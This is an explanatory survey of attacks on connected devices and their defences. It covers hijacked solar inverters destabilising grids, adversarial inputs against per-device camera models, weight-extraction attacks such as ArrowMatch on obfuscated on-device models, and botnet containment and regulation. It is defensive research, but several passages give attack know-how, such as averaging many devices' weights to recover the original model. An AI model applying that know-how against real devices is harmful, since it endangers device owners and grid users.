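An inverter converts the output of solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters are connected devices, and an attacker who controls them can cut supply instead of raising demand. The attacker can also change the inverters' reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work but helps keep the voltage steady. Switching air conditioners on and off doesn't let an attacker control reactive power separately from the power they consume.

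In *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025) used Australian market data to study whether such attacks threaten the whole grid, and their answer was "yes-and-no". A poorly timed attack would do little, because the grid holds reserves for accidents such as the failure of a power station. But those reserves don't rise and fall with solar output. On a sunny day with few heavy generators running to slow a fall in frequency, an attacker would need only a relatively small share of the country's rooftop solar to destabilize the grid. Each 1% of Australia's 20 gigawatts of rooftop solar is 200 megawatts, or 40,000 systems if a typical one supplies five kilowatts. The paper also describes an earlier study of New York, which found too few car chargers there for a successful attack.

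Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found 66,379 solar systems exposed to the internet in more than 150 countries, at least 11,826 of them associated with known flaws. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, they identified 571 vulnerable systems with a combined output of 41.1 megawatts and calculated the worst an attacker could do by controlling all of them.

| Study | Simulated grid | Devices under the attacker's control | Simulated result |
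|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small test grid, 315 megawatts | 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008 | 210,000 air conditioners | 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang, Cardenas and Baldick | North American region | 822,000 air conditioners | No protective cuts |
| Huang, Cardenas and Baldick | North American region | 24 million air conditioners | Up to 25% of demand cut; parts of the grid drift apart in frequency |
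| Shekari and colleagues | New England test grid | 150,000 devices of 3 kilowatts | Blackout in up to 91% of attempts |
| Raymaker and colleagues | Oahu | 571 solar systems | Voltage more than 10% too low at 18 of 37 nodes; 6 of 89 lines overloaded |

The Oahu simulation showed low voltage and overloaded lines, which can damage equipment and lead to outages, but it did not show a blackout. The number of devices is small partly because the 571 systems average 72 kilowatts each, as much as 72 of the air conditioners in *BlackIoT*. An island grid also has no neighbours to draw on, so the same 41.1 megawatts would matter far less in Texas. The researchers used product documentation and the control pages and services visible online to judge what an attacker could do, without breaking into anyone's system.

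Raymaker and colleagues describe a coordinated attack in December 2025 that used known flaws in internet-facing equipment to disrupt renewable energy systems across Poland. A later analysis estimated that a broader attack could have removed more than a gigawatt of generation at once.

The damage from an attack depends on where the compromised inverters are as well as how many there are. *Targeted Power System Frequency Attack via the Selection of Maliciously Controlled Inverters* (2026) points out that earlier studies took the set of compromised inverters as fixed, whereas a real attacker can choose the ones that would do the most damage. Grid operators can identify the same inverters and protect them first.

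## Protecting the model and the device

A camera manufacturer can try to keep deceptive inputs from fooling the camera's model, or try to keep intruders from changing its software. Almost none of the measures in the table do both.

| Defence | What it changes | Effect on deception | Effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Weights, before sale | Deceptive inputs become harder to find | None |
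| Randomness and input checks | The processing of each input | Stops some attackers who don't know the defence | None |
| A different model on each device | Weights or structure | An input found on one device works less often on others | None |
| Encryption and obfuscation | The stored model | Copying the model takes longer | Little |
| Trusted execution environment | Where the model runs | Hides the weights but not the answers | Protects what is inside it |
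| Secure start-up and signed files | Which software and models can run | Blocks a backdoor in the stored model | Blocks altered software at the next start |
| Remote integrity checks | What the maker can see | None | Reveals altered software |

### Training on hostile inputs

A common version of adversarial training, which adds hostile inputs to the training data, minimises

½J(x) + ½J(x + d),

where J is the loss, x is a genuine input and d is a hostile change that the engineers recalculate as the model improves. Training takes longer, but the finished model is no larger or slower. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that counts this among the few defences light enough for microcontrollers.

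Small models seem to benefit less from this training. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) gave it to two models that identify types of radio signal. Under the strongest attack, the model with about 800,000 parameters was right 63.1% of the time, and the one with about 230,000 was right only 50.8% of the time. The small model did better when they trained it to imitate the large one, including how much weight the large one gives to each part of the signal. All the extra work happens at the factory, so it adds no computation on the device.

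Adversarial training stopped 0% of cross-node attacks in both 2026 papers, but this result is less bad than it sounds. Let s be the share of attempted inputs that fool the attacker's own device, and C the share of those that also fool another device. The share of attempts that fool the other device is then s × C. If the two models are identical, C is 100% however good the training was. Adversarial training lowers s, so a test that counts only inputs that already fooled the attacker's device measures C and can't detect the benefit.

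Neither paper explicitly says it counted this way, but the 100% success rate on unprotected devices in *Mind Your Boundaries* suggests it. Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single crude step, and an attack succeeded only if it produced one particular wrong answer. That is unlikely to have happened on every image they tried.

The omission matters little for an attacker who can test thousands of inputs at home and use whichever works. Failed attempts only take time, so 0% is about right. It matters more for a burglar who needs to hide their own body from one detector and may find that nothing works. If training cut s from 100% to 50%, half of all attempts would fail on every device in the fleet.

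### Randomness and input checks

A model with randomized inference adds fresh noise to its calculations on every run, so its exact answer is unpredictable. Drawing random numbers takes little compute, but an attacker can run their own copy many times and design an input that works on average. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang and colleagues found that a network of this kind stopped at most 5.19% of cross-node attacks. That figure fell to 1.23% when the attacker could try each input five times, and to 0.78% with ten tries.

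As with printed patches, repeated tries help an attacker who wants a false alarm but hurt one who wants to hide. Suppose the noise in the doorbell camera's score has a standard deviation of 0.1. A burglar whose jacket lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.40 would still cross the 0.50 threshold in about 16% of frames, so the camera would have an 82% chance of catching them within ten frames. But an empty doorstep that scores 0.35 would cross it in about 7% of frames, giving a 50% chance of a false alarm within ten. The maker could get much the same result by lowering the threshold.

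Input checks compress or crop each picture before the model receives it, or use a second model to pick out suspicious ones, though a small device may not have enough memory for a second model. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) points out that transformations such as compression and cropping often reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures and work only against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who has opened one device of a fleet knows about the check and can include it in their calculations, as patch designers already do with a camera's image processor.

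### A different model on each device

Song and colleagues designed a defence to work even if the attacker has the factory model and its training data. After deployment, each device makes new models by adding secret random noise to the factory weights and retraining the model until it is accurate again. Retraining took 11 to 18 passes through the training data, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch.

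Adversarial inputs made using the factory model fooled a newly trained one only 7% to 17% of the time. To lower the risk further, the device runs up to 20 models on each picture and takes the majority answer. Disagreement among the models also serves as a warning, since 20 models gave conflicting answers on 51% of the adversarial inputs. On 99.5% of the inputs where all 20 agreed, none had been fooled.

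The design suits a car better than a doorbell because it needs substantial computing power and storage. Making 20 models took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a development board with a graphics processor, and the device also had to store the training images. Running 20 models takes far more computing than running one, although the researchers cut the time by up to a factor of five by stopping the vote once the result was clear.

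The low transfer rates are also partly due to the choice of attack. The researchers used nearly the faintest changes that would fool the factory model. Such an input barely crosses the boundary between two answers, so a slightly different model often still classifies it correctly. Stronger changes transferred more often, and a burglar using a printed patch has no reason to keep it faint.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shifts the work of protecting the model from the device to the seller. The seller adds a component R to the original model M, with a different secret pattern for each buyer. Each copy outputs M(x) + R(x), rescaled. R rises and falls steeply, so an attacker searching for deceptive inputs mostly finds weaknesses of R, which other copies don't share. In tests on German road signs, 0.5% of the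 deceptive inputs found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% for separately trained copies.

In those tests, the attacker could see only the final answers. Someone who extracts the model from the device could probably recognise R, remove it and attack M directly. The researchers assumed that hardware would keep the weights hidden. They also proposed a version without R, which mixes the model's own scores in a secret order. A model with n possible answers has n! such orders, so a detector that only distinguishes "person" from "no person" could have just two variants.

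### VeilNN changes structure and weights

The two defences from 2026, VeilNN and BMO, account for an attacker who can read every weight on their own device. With both, the maker creates a variant of the model for each device before distribution.

VeilNN inserts neurons whose contributions cancel out, splits some layers, merges others, and adds layers that together leave the data unchanged. These changes disguise the model but preserve its answers, so on their own they wouldn't stop an adversarial input. The changes to the weights have to do that. VeilNN writes each layer's weight matrix as

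W = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain patterns and Σ contains the strength of each pattern. It then adds different noise to the strengths on every device.

At moderate noise, the cross-node success rate fell to about 51%, averaged over five attack methods. VeilNN did best against the fast gradient sign method, which still succeeded 42% of the time, and worst against projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and succeeded 56% of the time. On the ordinary task, the variants deviated from the original model by an average of 3.29%, although the paper also reports an accuracy loss below 2.5% for nearly the same settings.

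Training a separate model for each device stopped 30% to 44% of attacks, depending on their strength, which is nearly as many as the 35% to 57% VeilNN stopped. A maker can't retrain a model for each of a million cameras, but it might be able to train ten versions. If inputs made on one version always fool that version and fool another 63% of the time, they would fool a camera picked at random 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 63% = 67% of the time. That is close to the 63% for a million separate models, but only until the attacker buys one camera of each version.

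The paper's theory doesn't explain why VeilNN works as well as it does. It caps the attacker's success at a constant times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the changes that best fool each of two variants. It assumes the noise is small compared with each strength. If the noise is at most 10%, cos θ is at least 0.98, so the same attack should work almost equally well on both variants. The measured protection must come from larger noise or from something the formula leaves out.

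### BMO changes the direction of the weights

BMO keeps the model's structure and treats each row of weights w as an arrow with a length and a direction:

m = |w|, u = w/m.

It adds random noise z to the direction u, restores the arrow's original length, and stores the result:

u′ = (u + αz)/|u + αz|, w′ = m·u′.

The entries of z vary about as much as those of u, and α sets the strength of the noise. For example, a row with two weights, (0.03, 0.04), has length 0.05 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise is (0.3, −0.4), the new direction is about (0.91, 0.41) and the new row is about (0.046, 0.020), which still has length 0.05. The maker does this once per device, so each device runs a model of the same size and at the same speed as the original.

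BMO can also add noise to only the largest entries of u. Adding noise to the top 10% cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 100% to 51%, and adding it to all entries cut the rate to about 32%.

Zhang and colleagues designed BMO on the theory that a row's length determines the answers to ordinary inputs, while its direction determines how the model responds to inputs near the boundary between two answers. Their results only partly support this. Noise in the lengths reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, but noise in the directions reduced it by up to 6.55 points, so the directions matter for ordinary inputs too. Noise in the directions did stop far more attacks, 45% on average compared with 12.5% for noise in the lengths.

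BMO stopped 68.68% of cross-node attacks and reduced accuracy by 1.08 percentage points. At the moderate noise that the researchers consider best (α from 0.4 to 0.6), it stopped 60.98%. Neither figure is directly comparable with VeilNN's 49%, because an attack in the BMO tests succeeded only if it produced one particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted in the VeilNN tests. Any wrong answer is easier to produce and is usually all a burglar needs.

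Results also varied by model type. At full noise, 11% of attacks still succeeded on convolutional networks, 21% on simple fully connected networks and 34% on vision transformers, a newer design for images. The table shows the share of attacks that BMO stopped in a separate test, which used a stronger attack and limited the loss of accuracy to 3.5 percentage points.

| Model | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Tiny colour photos (CIFAR-10) | Larger photos (ImageNet) |
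|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, convolutional | 69% | 40% | 41% |
| MobileNetV2, convolutional, for phones | 90% | 61% | 53% |
| DeiT-Tiny, transformer | 72% | 35% | 51% |
| DeiT-Small, transformer | 76% | 47% | 62% |
| MobileViT, mixed design for phones | 62% | 61% | 39% |

On average, BMO stopped 74% of these attacks on MNIST digits but only 49% on ImageNet, whose photographs are closest to what a camera captures. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32. The model in the headline result was 97.54% accurate, far above what such models usually reach on ImageNet, so that result probably also comes mostly from easy images.

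BMO also weakened as the changes to the image grew, stopping more than 65% of attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only about 55% at 0.1. The researchers consider larger changes unrealistic because people would notice them. This is reasonable for an edited photograph, but a patterned jacket can change pixels by much more. Neither paper tested printed patterns or models that search a whole scene for people.

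### Recovering the original from several devices

Both defences are much weaker against someone who has the maker's original model. Against VeilNN, such an attacker succeeded 80.03% of the time. BMO stopped at most 45.99% of these attacks even at full noise, so more than half succeeded. At the same noise level, an attacker with only one device's variant succeeded about 11% of the time on other devices.

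The original model may not be hard to get. A maker that introduces variants in an update has already sold devices with the unmodified model, and anyone who kept one without updating it can open it and copy the model. An attacker can also open several new devices and average their models' weights. Suppose a weight is 0.010 in the original, and the maker adds independent random noise of about 0.010 to it on each device. The noise is positive on some devices and negative on others, so it mostly cancels in the average. The average over k devices is off by about 0.010/√k, which is 0.001 for 100 devices.

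BMO makes this easier because every variant has the same structure and the same row lengths. The attacker averages the k versions of a row and stretches the result to the length that all of them share. If a row has many weights and BMO adds noise to all of them, the similarity between the recovered direction and the original (the cosine of the angle between them) is about

1/√(1 + α²/k).

The last column of the table applies this to the weighted sum used earlier. It shows how much of an adversarial input's effect remains at full noise (α = 1) on a device that the attacker hasn't opened.

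| Devices opened | Similarity to the original | Effect kept on another device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 25 | 0.98 | 69% |
| The original itself | 1.00 | 71% |

An attacker with ten devices gets most of the benefit of having the original model. The maker could not solve this by choosing noise that doesn't average to zero, because the attacker would then recover the centre of the variants, which is an even better base for attacking them than the original.

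Neither paper tested averaging. The BMO paper acknowledges that an attacker could infer the original from many variants, but its experiments gave the attacker the original and didn't estimate how many devices the attack would take. The VeilNN paper warns that statistics from many devices could reveal the original weights, and VeilNN varies the structure between devices partly for this reason. If one device has 12 layers and another has 15, their weights don't line up and the attacker can't average them directly. The researchers tested VeilNN against several model-extraction tools, but not against an attacker who first lines up the layers.

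Some of VeilNN's structural changes look reversible. An attacker can rejoin the two halves of a split layer, and can multiply two layers into one if only multiplication and addition happen between them. The noise would make the inserted parts harder to identify, so it's unclear how many devices this would take.

*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) reports the closest experiment, in which buyers of the 2021 design combined their copies to attack another user's. They looked for one input that worked on all their copies and then tried it on the victim's. Their success rose in proportion to the number of copies. An improved defence varies the strength of R according to how close an input is to the boundary between two answers, and with it success levelled off at about 15%. But these attackers could see only the copies' answers, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker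 who can average the weights.

### Encryption and obfuscation

Variants reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen model, while encryption and obfuscation make the model harder to steal. Encryption no longer protects the model once the device decrypts it. Obfuscation disguises the model, for example by renaming its parts, adding layers that do nothing, or turning it into ordinary program code.

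Huang and colleagues report that ModelObfuscator slows a model by only about 1% but uses about 20% more working memory and adds 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app. Even 3.2 megabytes is a lot next to a five-megabyte camera model. With another tool, DynaMO, attackers could extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, but it used 28% more memory.

An obfuscated model still has to give the right answers, so its real calculations must happen somewhere on the device, where an attacker can look for them. If obfuscation preserves the model's answers, an adversarial input that fools one copy will also fool the others.

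### Running the model in protected hardware

Running a whole model inside a trusted execution environment hides its weights but can be slow, mainly because the protected area often can't use the device's graphics processor or accelerator. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times for large language models, and *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports 112 times. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that newer hardware is beginning to remove this limit but isn't widely available.

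The slowdown is much smaller if the protected area can use the accelerator. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed such a system, *TZ-LLM*, for Arm processors, which are common in phones. According to Huang and colleagues' survey, it increased the wait before an answer began by 5.2% to 28.3% and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3% to 4.9%. A camera's detector is far smaller than a language model and should be easier to protect, if the camera's chip has a trusted execution environment.

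Many designs settle for protecting only part of the model. The light calculations stay inside the protected area, while an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. The usual disguise shuffles the columns of each weight matrix and multiplies each column by a secret number. The protected area stores the order and the numbers, so it can correct the results.

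Wang, Dong and colleagues broke this disguise with an attack called ArrowMatch. Shuffling moves a column and multiplying changes its length, but neither changes its direction. Most private models start as public ones, and further training changes the direction of their columns only slightly. The attacker therefore compares the direction of each disguised column with those in the public model and picks the closest match.

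Suppose a public column is (3, 4), the maker's training changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the disguise multiplies it by 10 to give (31, 39). The disguised column has a cosine similarity of 0.9996 to (3, 4) but only 0.03 to another public column, (4, −3), so the attacker can easily match it to (3, 4). The attacker then uses the public column to estimate the right length and trains the result briefly on a small amount of data.

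ArrowMatch recovered the private weights with more than 98% accuracy and broke all the lightweight disguises the researchers tested. The stolen models performed almost as well as if the weights had been unprotected. The attack needs a public model related to the private one, so it wouldn't work in this form against a maker that trained its model from scratch, but few makers of cheap cameras are likely to do that.

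Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed a better disguise, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of every column by adding a multiple of one secret vector. It withstood ArrowMatch and ran 2.83 times faster than a fully protected model. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) showed how to break it, because using the same vector throughout creates a pattern that reveals the added parts. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) described a systematic attack on the whole family of such disguises, along with two new building blocks meant to resist it. Given this record, a maker shouldn't rely on the newest disguise lasting long.

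Even perfect hardware protection hides only the weights. Attackers can still show pictures to their own camera and observe its outputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues treated about a million such queries as feasible. If every camera has the same model, an input found this way works on all of them. Protected hardware and per-device variants complement each other, since the hardware stops the attacker from averaging the weights and the variants limit what the attacker can learn by querying one device. There seems to be no experiment on the combination, apart from tests that assumed the hardware works.

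### Secure start-up and signed models

Other measures protect the device from takeover. In secure start-up, a small program in unchangeable memory checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and apps.

Each check relies on a digital signature. The maker signs its software with a private key that it never puts on a device. The device has only a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. This avoids the weakness of the Philips Hue lamps described earlier, which all held the same secret key.

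The maker can sign the model in the same way. The device calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the one the maker signed. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check would catch a backdoor added to the stored file. The signature also has to cover the settings and the code that prepares each image. Signing the model alone wouldn't have stopped the researchers who edited the Wyze camera's thresholds.

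These checks add fairly little overhead. According to the survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, secure start-up is practical for microcontrollers, but obfuscation and TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, are not. For phones, Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that verifies the model's hash and unlocks its weights with a key tied to the app. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up and worked with 37 of 43 apps. However, the checking code runs in the app itself, so an attacker who controls the phone can alter it.

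A signature shows who made the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The Wyze firmware with the command-injection flaw was genuine. Malware that gets into a product before the maker signs it, as may have happened with the TV boxes infected at the factory, passes every signature check. Secure start-up also wouldn't have stopped Mirai, which ran only in working memory. For the same reason, it doesn't detect an attacker who flips bits in a model after the device has loaded it.

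### Checking a device from a distance

Remote attestation lets the maker check a device's software without visiting the device. The maker's server sends the device a random number. Protected hardware on the device measures the installed software and signs the measurement together with the random number. The server then compares the measurement with the expected value. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder can't replay an answer recorded before the break-in.

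Most such checks measure stored files or programs as they load. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) describes a way to check the model while it runs. The maker adjusts the model so its internal values carry a hidden mark, and a program in the trusted execution environment looks for that mark. In tests on language models, the method resisted attempts to replace the model or forge the mark.

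Per-device variants make these checks more complicated. A maker with a million identical cameras needs only one expected hash for the model, but if each camera has its own variant, the maker needs a separate hash or signature for each one. These are easy to compute, but the server that creates the variants has access to the original model and the signing key, so an intruder on that server could defeat both the variants and the signatures.

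Remote checks also can't detect deception, because a deceived camera still runs exactly the software and model its maker installed. When a camera fails the check, the maker knows someone has changed it but still has to repair it or take it off the network.

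## Containing an outbreak through updates, network separation and legal duties

A manufacturer that finds an intruder in one camera has to keep that intruder out of the others. Some of this work happens years earlier, at the factory, and some depends on people the manufacturer doesn't control, such as the owner of the home router. Real incidents show that switching off a flawed cloud function works, but few people have measured how well network separation works.

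### Passwords and services at the factory

Mirai broke into devices by trying ten logins from a list of 62. Giving each camera its own random factory password of eight lower-case letters and digits blocks this attack, because there are about 2.8 trillion possible passwords and ten guesses have about a 1 in 280 billion chance of success. Shipping devices with their maintenance interfaces switched off blocks the route Kimwolf used against TV boxes.

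A unique password can still be easy to work out if it depends on the device's serial number, as it did on some Unitree robots and Ecovacs vacuums. A keyed hash is safer. It mixes the serial number with a secret that only the maker holds, so reading the number off the box doesn't reveal the password.

The evidence for these measures is that the malware's list of logins would have been useless against unique passwords. Nobody seems to have compared infection rates before and after a country made unique passwords compulsory. Neither measure helps with a TV box infected before sale.

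### An inventory of devices and models

Without an inventory, a maker can't tell which products need a repair, although the inventory itself doesn't block any route of spread. If a supplier's person detector turns out to have a backdoor, the maker has to know which cameras use that detector and which version each one has.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on connected products, will require makers to keep a software bill of materials that lists at least a product's top-level software components. Makers can choose whether to share it with buyers. The requirement doesn't mention learned models. Cherappa and colleagues recommend that makers sign and version their models too, so that they can trace a bad model and return to an earlier version. Listing the model files in the firmware isn't enough, because that list would have missed the model the Wyze camera actually used.

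### Separating devices on the network

Network separation puts devices into groups that can't contact each other. In an office with 200 devices on one network, the first infected device can reach the other 199. If the office splits them into 20 groups of ten, that device can reach only nine. At home, the nearest equivalent is a guest network for the cameras and TV boxes. This keeps them away from the family's laptops, although some routers still let devices on the guest network reach each other.

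Network separation closes the route between devices inside a building, which Kimwolf used to get from rented proxy connections to TV boxes. It doesn't help if the proxy software runs on the vulnerable box itself, because the attacker doesn't need to cross from another device. It also doesn't block Bluetooth, which carried the worm between Unitree's robots, or commands from the maker's own cloud service.

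### Declared traffic profiles

An infected camera on a separate network can still attack the rest of the internet. Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), which the internet standard RFC 8520 defined in 2019, addresses this. When the camera joins the network, it gives the router the web address of a file that lists the connections the camera needs, perhaps to the maker's cloud service and a time server. The router downloads the file, checks the maker's signature on it, and blocks all other connections.

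A router that enforces a profile would stop all of a Mirai-infected camera's probes to random addresses from leaving the home network. The method also needs no examples of past attacks, unlike a learned detector such as ARIoTEDef. NIST and several companies built demonstration networks with MUD and published the results in 2021, and their equipment blocked connections outside the profile. That shows the mechanism works, but not how much it would slow a real botnet, because few home routers or device makers support it.

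MUD suits a light bulb better than a TV box, the kind of device Kimwolf mostly infected. A TV box that runs any app its owner installs needs to contact almost any address, so its profile would permit nearly everything. An infected device might also give the router the address of a more permissive profile, unless a certificate ties the device to its own profile. Profiles have to allow traffic to the manufacturer's cloud service, so MUD wouldn't have stopped commands sent through the flaw in Shark's cloud service.

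### How many devices a fix has to reach

An update removes the flaw itself. If owners install it on a share p of the vulnerable devices, a random scanner finds the remaining ones less often, and the infection rate b in the Mirai model falls to b(1 − p). With g again as the share of infected devices that restart each hour, the outbreak dies out when

p > 1 − g/b.

With Mirai's b of 0.5545, the share that needs the fix depends heavily on how long an infection lasts:

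| Average time until an infected device is clean | Share of vulnerable devices that need the fix |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 82% |
| 1 day | 92.5% |
| 1 week | 98.9% |
| 30 days | 99.7% |

The same formula gives the share of vulnerable devices that would have to sit behind routers enforcing traffic profiles.

Newer malware pushes devices toward the bottom of the table. Help Net Security's *New Mirai variants target routers and DVRs in parallel campaigns* describes Nexcorium, a botnet program for video recorders that has four ways to start again after a restart. Restarting the recorder no longer removes the malware, so almost every owner has to install the fix. This is a good argument for automatic updates, since it's unlikely that 99% of camera owners would install a fix by hand.

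### Signed, staged and reversible updates

Attackers can also use the update system, because whoever controls it can reach the whole fleet. Signing updates stops an outsider from sending a false one, but not someone who has stolen the signing key. Staging limits the damage in that case. The maker sends each update to a small group of devices first, watches them, and sends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

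The test group has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If an update breaks one device in 1,000, a trial on 10,000 devices will produce about ten failures, while a trial on 100 has a 90% chance of producing none. A trial won't reveal malicious code that waits a month before doing anything.

The best-known evidence for releasing updates in stages comes from ordinary computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company then introduced staged releases for that kind of update. But two one-day trials before the general release would delay a fix by 48 hours, and in the Mirai model, malware infected half of the vulnerable devices in 11.5 hours. A maker therefore needs a faster procedure for flaws that attackers are already using.

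Rollback, the ability to return to an earlier version, repairs a bad update. But the old version may contain a flaw that attackers know, and because its signature is genuine, an intruder who can trigger a rollback can bring that flaw back. Makers can prevent this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in protected memory and raising it after each security fix, though this leaves fewer versions to fall back on.

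### Updating the model separately

A new model can block attacks that software fixes can't, such as a printed pattern that hides people from every camera in a fleet. It can also make the camera perform worse, so it needs different tests from a software fix. Cherappa and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, as with software, with rollback and monitoring of error rates. They also recommend testing the robustness of every compressed version again, which they rate as highly feasible on small devices. These recommendations come from a literature review and do not seem to have been tried in the field.

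Makers have practical reasons to deliver software fixes separately from model updates. A fix for a command-injection flaw shouldn't wait while engineers retrain a person detector, and an owner who dislikes the new detector should still be able to install the fix. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to separate security updates from functionality updates where technically feasible. A model retrained to resist a known adversarial pattern could count as either, and the Act doesn't settle which.

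Rollback needs particular care if each device has its own variant of the model. A maker that responds to one faulty variant by restoring the original common model on every device also restores the weakness they all shared.

### A router that nobody could patch

In March 2025, researchers disclosed a command-injection flaw in D-Link's DIR-823X routers, and a working demonstration was publicly available for a time. SC Media's *Discontinued D-Link routers subjected to Mirai botnet targeting* dates the first known attacks to early March 2026, when attackers began installing a new Mirai variant called tuxnokill. GCVE's *CVE-2025-29635*, an entry in a public flaw database, records that the US agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 24 April.

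A year would normally be enough time to install a fix, but no fix was available. According to BeyondMachines, D-Link had ended support for the router in November 2024, four months before the disclosure. The latest firmware still has the flaw, and D-Link makes no exceptions to its end-of-support policy when attacks begin. SC Media says instead that the company discontinued the routers in 2025. On either account, owners who kept their firmware up to date were still exposed.

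The database entry describes the attacker as "authorized", which suggests that the attack requires a login. If so, a strong password would have protected some owners after support ended. Network separation would have helped these router owners less than camera owners, because the router enforces the separation and an attacker who controls it can change the rules.

### After support ends

A device keeps working after its maker stops issuing security updates. Researchers and criminals continue to find flaws in it, and each new flaw remains unpatched until the owner throws the device away. If sales are steady and people keep a product for ten years but the maker supports each unit for only the first five, half of the units in use have no support.

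Buyers often can't find out in advance how long a device will receive updates. In 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission looked up 184 connected products and couldn't find this information on the makers' web pages for nearly 89% of them. The owner of an unsupported device can replace it, disconnect it from the internet, or sometimes install software written by volunteers. For many cheap cameras, only the first two are realistic, and a camera that relies on a cloud service is of little use offline.

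### Cutting off a device or a cloud function

Disconnecting a device can contain an attack when no fix exists or a fix would arrive too late. If the attack passes through the maker's cloud service, the maker can do this without waiting for owners to install anything, as Unitree and SharkNinja did.

Internet providers can cut off devices too. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled trial with 220 customers of a medium-sized provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider restricted some customers' connections to a page of instructions until they dealt with the infection, and 92% of these customers were clean within 14 days. An email alone made no measurable difference. But 58% to 74% of infections in groups that received no warning also disappeared, perhaps because people restarted their devices, so the restriction accounts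 for only part of the 92%. Only 5% of the customers who got rid of the malware were reinfected in the next five months. The cleanup and reinfection rates would probably both be worse for a program like Nexcorium, which survives a restart.

An attacker who steals the ability to switch off a fleet can disable every lock or robot in it at once, which may be the harm the maker was trying to prevent. A robot also needs a safe way to stop, because cutting its power while it is carrying something heavy near people may hurt someone.

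### What botnets did after takedowns

A typical takedown seizes the servers or internet addresses that a botnet's operators use to send commands. The infected devices stop receiving these commands but keep the same flaws and often the same malware. If malware spreads as fast as in the Mirai model, an operator can infect most of them again within a day. A takedown without repairs therefore delays a competent operator only until they set up new servers and find the first victims.

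Kimwolf's operators adapted quickly to losing their control domains. The Chinese security firm XLab reported that this happened at least three times in December 2025, and that the operators then began publishing their servers' addresses through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can cancel them. The police action of March 2026 went further by hitting four large botnets at once, but counts of flood attacks since then do not show whether it had a lasting effect.

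The FBI tried both seizure and repair against KV-botnet, a botnet used by Chinese state-backed hackers. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked its return. Most of these routers no longer received updates, and restarting them would remove the block. JDY, once part of the same botnet, has more than doubled in size since January 2024.

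Arrests haven't ended the problem. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but their code was already public, and Help Net Security notes that Mirai remains active after repeated takedowns. Takedowns are still worth doing because they interrupt attacks and cost criminals money, but they would achieve more if someone repaired or replaced the infected devices before the attacks resumed.

### What makers must do, and by when

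Fixing security flaws costs makers money long after the sale, and the person hit by a flood of traffic from hijacked cameras is rarely someone who bought one. Governments have therefore begun to set minimum legal duties. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Start date | Main duties | Test of the model against adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a published end date for updates | No |
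| EU radio-equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks and personal data, and against payment fraud | None named |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Warning of exploited flaws and severe incidents within 24 hours | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, security updates, usually at least five years of support | None named |
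| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | Not explicitly |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Labels hoped for in 2027 | Voluntary label | Technical standards not final |

The UK rules are the narrowest. They forbid passwords that follow a simple sequence or are derived from the serial number without proper encryption or keyed hashing, which would rule out the weakness in Unitree's robots. They require sellers to publish how long updates will continue but set no minimum, so a maker can comply by promising a very short period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

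The EU's radio-equipment rules already apply to new products and cover most wireless products that connect to the internet. The wider duties of the Cyber Resilience Act are still a year away. That Act will require makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, to switch on automatic security updates by default where applicable, and to limit the harm their products do to other networks. The support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Makers must also state the month and year when support ends.

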